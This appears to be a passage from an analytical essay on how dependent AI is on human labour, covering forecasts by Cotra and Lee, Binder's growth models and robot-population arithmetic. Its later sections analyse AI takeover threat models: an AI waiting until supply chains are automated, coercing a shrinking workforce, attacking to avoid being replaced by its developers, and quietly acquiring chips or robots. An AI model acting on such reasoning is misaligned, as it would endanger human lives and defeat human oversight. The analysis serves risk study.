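An AI industry could become much less dependent on people long before it could do without them. If it needed ten thousand workers instead of ten million, it would still fail Cotra's test for self-sufficiency, but the smaller workforce would be much easier to replace, bribe or threaten. Cotra and Lee discussed such weaker milestones in their debate, and Cotra expects at least one of them to matter more directly for policy than full self-sufficiency.

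### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra measures an industry's dependence by how far its output would fall if all its human workers stopped. In Planned Obsolescence she defines three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** the machines can produce something by themselves, however little.
- **Parity:** removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached this point, since a human player with an AI partner can only avoid doing harm by accepting all its moves.

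Farming has not even reached adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100 per cent without farmers. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because most of the yield depends on both farmers and machines. An industry can therefore be highly automated and still depend completely on people.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chips, fabs, power stations and everything else that AI runs on. She thinks research is very close to adequacy and may already have reached it. It would be hard to tell, because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could only just do it. She expects parity in research a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs would learn physical skills from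 far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mostly require building enough robots and other machines for them to control.

Even adequacy in production would not be enough for self-sufficiency. The site in the earlier example has 100,000 accelerators and loses a fifth of them each year. If machines alone could make 5,000 replacements a year, production would be adequate, but the site would shrink towards 25,000 accelerators. It would shrink further if the factories needed the lost computing power.

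### Counting the workers

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees. Neither gives a calculation, and nobody appears to have published a full count.

The number of people AI would still need depends heavily on how one counts them. By rough common estimates, generating and delivering electricity employs about 20 million people worldwide, and data centres use around 2 per cent of that electricity. A proportional share would be 400,000 workers, but far more would have to keep working, because a power station that sends 2 per cent of its output to a data centre can't run with 2 per cent of its staff.

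Workers also need other workers to feed, house and care for them, so the formula for robots that repair one another, R = W / (1 − r), applies to people too. If supporting each worker took half of one person's labour, 10 million people working directly for the AI industry would require a total workforce of 20 million.

Cotra's guess applies to today's AI population and methods. An AI that could run on only a few slow chips might need far fewer people, and that lower number matters more for whether it could survive a catastrophe.

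For now, the AI industry needs more workers. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes labour as a binding constraint on new data centres, which need electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians. One American union aims to bring more than 100,000 electricians into the trade.

### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Lee, using the same definition, puts the chance of this population existing within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

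They disagree most about how long it would take to go from a working robot to a large robot workforce. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. His example is Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. When he saw them at George Mason University, they worked well and seemed to need no major hardware breakthrough. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere.

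Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if production of good robots were doubling every year. If production started at 10,000 a year and no robots wore out, the total would pass 10 million after ten years, 100 million after fourteen and a billion after seventeen. Robots could then meet her ten-year forecast only if about 10 million were enough.

The current trend in robot production is also a weak guide to future growth. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* notes that doubling production is much easier from a few hundred robots than from half a million, and that most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. It still treats the trend as some evidence, because humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage.

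Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much more intelligent and that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan is less optimistic about the speed of adoption. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, he argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. If he is right, AI will be slow to acquire some of the tacit knowledge used in fabs and mines, however intelligent it is.

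Lee's forecast is also longer because he expects that people will still have to do small tasks that machines leave undone. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks, and she thinks AI might skip the robot economy by inventing tiny self-copying machines. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a route like this, but thinks it could take decades.

Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people before it became fully self-sufficient. Lee thinks this would be possible at least a decade earlier, with people wearing cameras and earpieces and doing as the AI told them, but he doubts they would put up with it. Cotra suggested that such a system might eventually need only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, while Lee thought it would need far more people.

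Yamakawa's chatbot forecast of more than a century is much weaker evidence than either of these. The chatbots chose from a five-level scale whose top level meant a problem might take over a century. In four of the five runs, they rated his 21 technologies as harder to develop with less human help, and hardest for AIs alone in space. In the fifth run, a chatbot that had already given this order once reversed it and rated space the easiest. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions too much.

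### How fast a robot economy could grow

If robots could do all physical work, growth might close the rest of the gap quickly. *The industrial explosion*, by the research group Forethought, estimates that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses American input-output tables to reach a similar figure in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* (2026).

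Binder calculates how fast an economy would grow if it put all its output back into production. In simplified form,

x = Ax + (g + δ)Kx.

Here x lists each industry's yearly output, A shows what the industries use up per unit of output, and K shows the equipment they need per unit of output. δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year, and g is the growth rate. For a single industry this becomes g = (1 − a)/k − δ. As an invented example, if each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and needs 60 cents' worth of equipment, and 5 per cent of the equipment wears out each year, the industry grows at a rate of 0.78 a year and doubles in under eleven months.

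Binder then adds the cost of replacing workers. He assumes a robot costs $30,000 and works almost all the time. At $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in six weeks. He estimates computing needs by assuming that a thousand trillion operations a second would match a human brain, though the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. On that assumption, one server could replace more than a hundred workers, because people work only about 2,000 hours a year.

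| Assumption | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with factories running at emergency levels | 10 to 11 months |
| Robots and computing ten times as costly, factories running as now | Just over two years |
| Construction delays included | Well under two years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Nearly two years |
| Faster production methods | Four to eight months |

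The last row comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, which considers changes such as cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Even if poorer ores meant that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two or three times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year.

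Today's economy could not start growing at that speed, because it has few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Binder writes in AI Frontiers that total output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, while robot production could rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

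Production could keep growing even if ordinary customers stopped buying, because demand would matter little to an AI that wanted more factories for its own purposes, and governments in an arms race might keep buying.

Chips are a more serious problem. In the comments on Part 1, one reader argued that chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that it could limit growth, if not at first then after about four doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by investing more in chipmaking. He also conceded that a bottleneck within a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

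That concession matters because an input that makes up a small share of costs can still be essential, just as a lunar factory that can produce 96 per cent of its own mass may be unable to make any of the chips it needs. A table of about 400 industries doesn't show whether anyone can make more of a particular mirror. ASML's plans would double the number of EUV machines in a little over three years, much more slowly than Binder's economy would double. Production of older kinds of chip might be easier to expand.

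Binder's calculation also assumes that AI can already do all the work, which is the main point in dispute between Cotra and Lee. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum says that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. The comment introduces a copy of Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026).

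Fast growth would not by itself make AI independent of people. Binder says that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the economy could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could do that one. He expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then. Until AI could do those tasks, the economy would still stop if people disappeared.

The number of people working for AI might rise at first. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described superintelligent AIs converting car factories to make robots and paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. Unskilled workers would point their phones at a job, and an AI would tell them where each part went. Kokotajlo thinks a robot economy might eventually double every few weeks, because grass can grow that fast.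 The example of grass shows only that physics allows such growth, and nobody knows how to build a machine economy that achieves it.

### Starting again from scrap

Byrnes, who argued that chipmaking could be much simpler than it is now, also thinks an AI could start with very little. He imagines that everyone has died, leaving one AI as clever as John von Neumann, running on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots can salvage chips and solar cells to run more copies of the AI, and build more robots from scavenged parts. His critic had said that the AI would lose power within weeks or months as generators broke down. After Byrnes pointed out that this AI had its own solar power, the critic agreed that it could rebuild supply chains "from scratch", though painfully and slowly.

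The critic may have conceded too much. Local solar power answers the objection about the grid, but two robots might easily break before they built a third. Suppose each robot builds another every six months on average and lasts a year on average, with construction and failure both happening at random. If b is the rate of building and d the rate of failure, the chance that a group of n robots eventually dies out is

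(d/b)ⁿ.

If b is 2 a year and d is 1, the chance of extinction is one in four when starting with two robots and about one in a thousand when starting with ten. Starting with a few more robots would therefore make extinction much less likely, unless a flaw in their shared design stopped them all.

If the group survived its first years, it could grow quickly. At these invented rates, two robots would become about 2,200 on average after seven years. By then, half the accelerators that had run throughout would have failed, though many of those switched off and kept dry might still work. The AI would have to build its first fab before the salvage ran out or decayed, and nobody knows how many robots that would take. Byrnes's story makes it plausible that a small group could get through the first few years, but it is much weaker evidence that the group could replace its chips.

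Byrnes's scenario also shows the limits of estimating an AI's needs from today's workforce. Lee's estimate of tens of millions is for running a modern society with many products and mines, whereas Byrnes's AI could start with almost no industry, live off what people left behind and accept years of very slow progress. An AI that could do this would need far fewer bodies than Lee assumes.

### Does needing people stop an AI from killing them?

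AI Impacts argues that an AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason not to kill everyone before it had tested every part of its supply chain. It would need to survive to pursue those goals, and it could not be confident of surviving without those tests. Reading about chipmaking or having robots with good hands would not be enough. People would also notice the tests more easily than hidden bad intentions, because a semiconductor factory is hard to conceal.

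This is a good argument against a sudden attack by an AI in something like today's world, but not against a later attack by an AI that waits. If Cotra is right that companies will automate their supply chains for profit, the companies will run the tests themselves, in public, and fix whatever fails. Nobody would find it suspicious that an AI was learning to run a fab if its owners had asked it to.

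An AI could also take control while people were still working. Cotra thinks it might hold power securely and still rely on people for key physical tasks. AI Impacts replies that people with the relevant skills are spread around the world, so enslaving or persuading them all would be much harder than winning over a small group. But most of these workers would not need to know about a takeover. A quartz miner already works for wages without knowing which computers will use the quartz, and Kokotajlo's construction workers would be employees too.

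Coercion becomes easier as the workforce shrinks. Cotra says that once AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could meet that need. A strike by ten million workers in many countries would be hard to break, but an AI that needed only 500 technicians might find replacements for any who refused.

The AI might also attack too early. The deterrent depends on what the AI believes about its supply chain, and those beliefs may be wrong. Even an AI that judged its chances correctly might take a gamble it would probably lose if it expected waiting to be worse. Suppose it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of surviving without people, but only a 20 per cent chance of achieving its goals if it waits, because its developers plan to replace it. If it cares only about those goals, it will attack. It will probably fail in the end, but only after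 killing people.

AI Impacts accepts that an AI might not care about its own survival, but argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seek power. It compares an attack by an AI that has not secured its supply chain to murder-suicide, which does happen among people. A commenter objected that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them.

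Needing some people would not give an AI a reason to spare everyone. If it needed 80 million workers, including those who supported the others, it would need only about 1 per cent of humanity. Killing everyone else would disrupt those workers' work, which might deter the AI for a while, but less so as it automated more of the economy. Dependence on a small workforce is therefore evidence against human extinction in the near term, but much weaker evidence against mass death or a permanent loss of human control.

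Yamakawa sees this dependence as leverage that people might keep by deliberately delaying AI's self-sufficiency, though he warns that an AI that wanted to survive might resent the delay and come into conflict with them. Binder has a similar worry about human rulers, who need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. He thinks that if machines filled both roles, people could lose much of their influence over the state, as they often have in countries that rely on oil revenue. So people could lose power as dependence on them shrinks, even if no AI ever disobeys its owners.

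Fix, who argued that only very long evolution has ever produced a self-sustaining body, thinks AI poses no existential threat to deter. In *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (Economics from the Top Down, 2023), he writes that the existential risk from AI without such a body is "precisely zero". He says ChatGPT would last a few seconds at best if people stopped powering and repairing its computers, and that the worst a rogue program could do is make people pull its plug.

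Fix is right that an AI on today's hardware could not long outlive humanity. But his conclusion doesn't follow, because an AI would not have to outlive people to kill them or take control of them. Fix himself says that any tool that augments human abilities is dangerous, and gives the example of calculators helping armies aim their weapons. An AI that helped someone make a deadly virus could do its harm before anyone switched it off. Switching an AI off would also be much harder if it ran the power stations, or if the people who could switch it off depended on it.

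His estimate is also right only if the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient is exactly zero. No designed body has sustained itself so far, which suggests that building one will be hard, but not that nobody ever will. Lee, who doubts that AI will become self-sufficient in the next twenty years, still thinks it probably will eventually.

### Signs that dependence is shrinking

The most direct indicator would be the number of people who would have to keep working for AI to survive. Cotra wants someone to map AI production, and would use the map to track this number. The total could mislead while the industry is growing. If AI capacity rose tenfold and each unit needed a quarter as many workers, the workforce would be two and a half times as large, even though machines were doing a larger share of the work. A useful count would therefore include the workers needed per unit of computing power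 and the smallest workforce that could keep a small AI population going.

Cotra and Lee would both track progress in humanoid robots. Cotra would look at how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids companies make, and whether general-purpose robots get better at handling small surprises. If robot technology did not improve over the next couple of years, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee cares particularly about cost and ease of repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would make him think self-sufficiency could come relatively soon. Since most buyers don't yet use their humanoids for productive work, hours of useful labour would be a better measure than sales.

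If specialised machines took over most tasks and companies made few humanoids, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role, but Cotra would count any automation that removed people from the industry as progress towards self-sufficiency. They could settle the question by checking whether the last few workers at automated mines, power stations and fabs left or stayed to do the jobs the machines couldn't.

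Trials without people would be more informative than either count. A company could keep staff out of a data centre or power station and record how long it ran before someone had to go in, then repeat the trial with no deliveries of spare parts. If those periods grew from days to years, and the same happened at the factories that made the parts, AI would be depending less on people even if the number of employees had not changed.

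Cotra also suggests watching AIs for signs that they are moving towards self-sufficiency, as any AI trying to take over would have to. Signs might include an AI acquiring chips, electricity or robots that its assigned work did not require. These would be clearest while people still controlled most of the supply chain. Once companies had handed that control to AIs, an AI might be able to get more robots just by ordering them.
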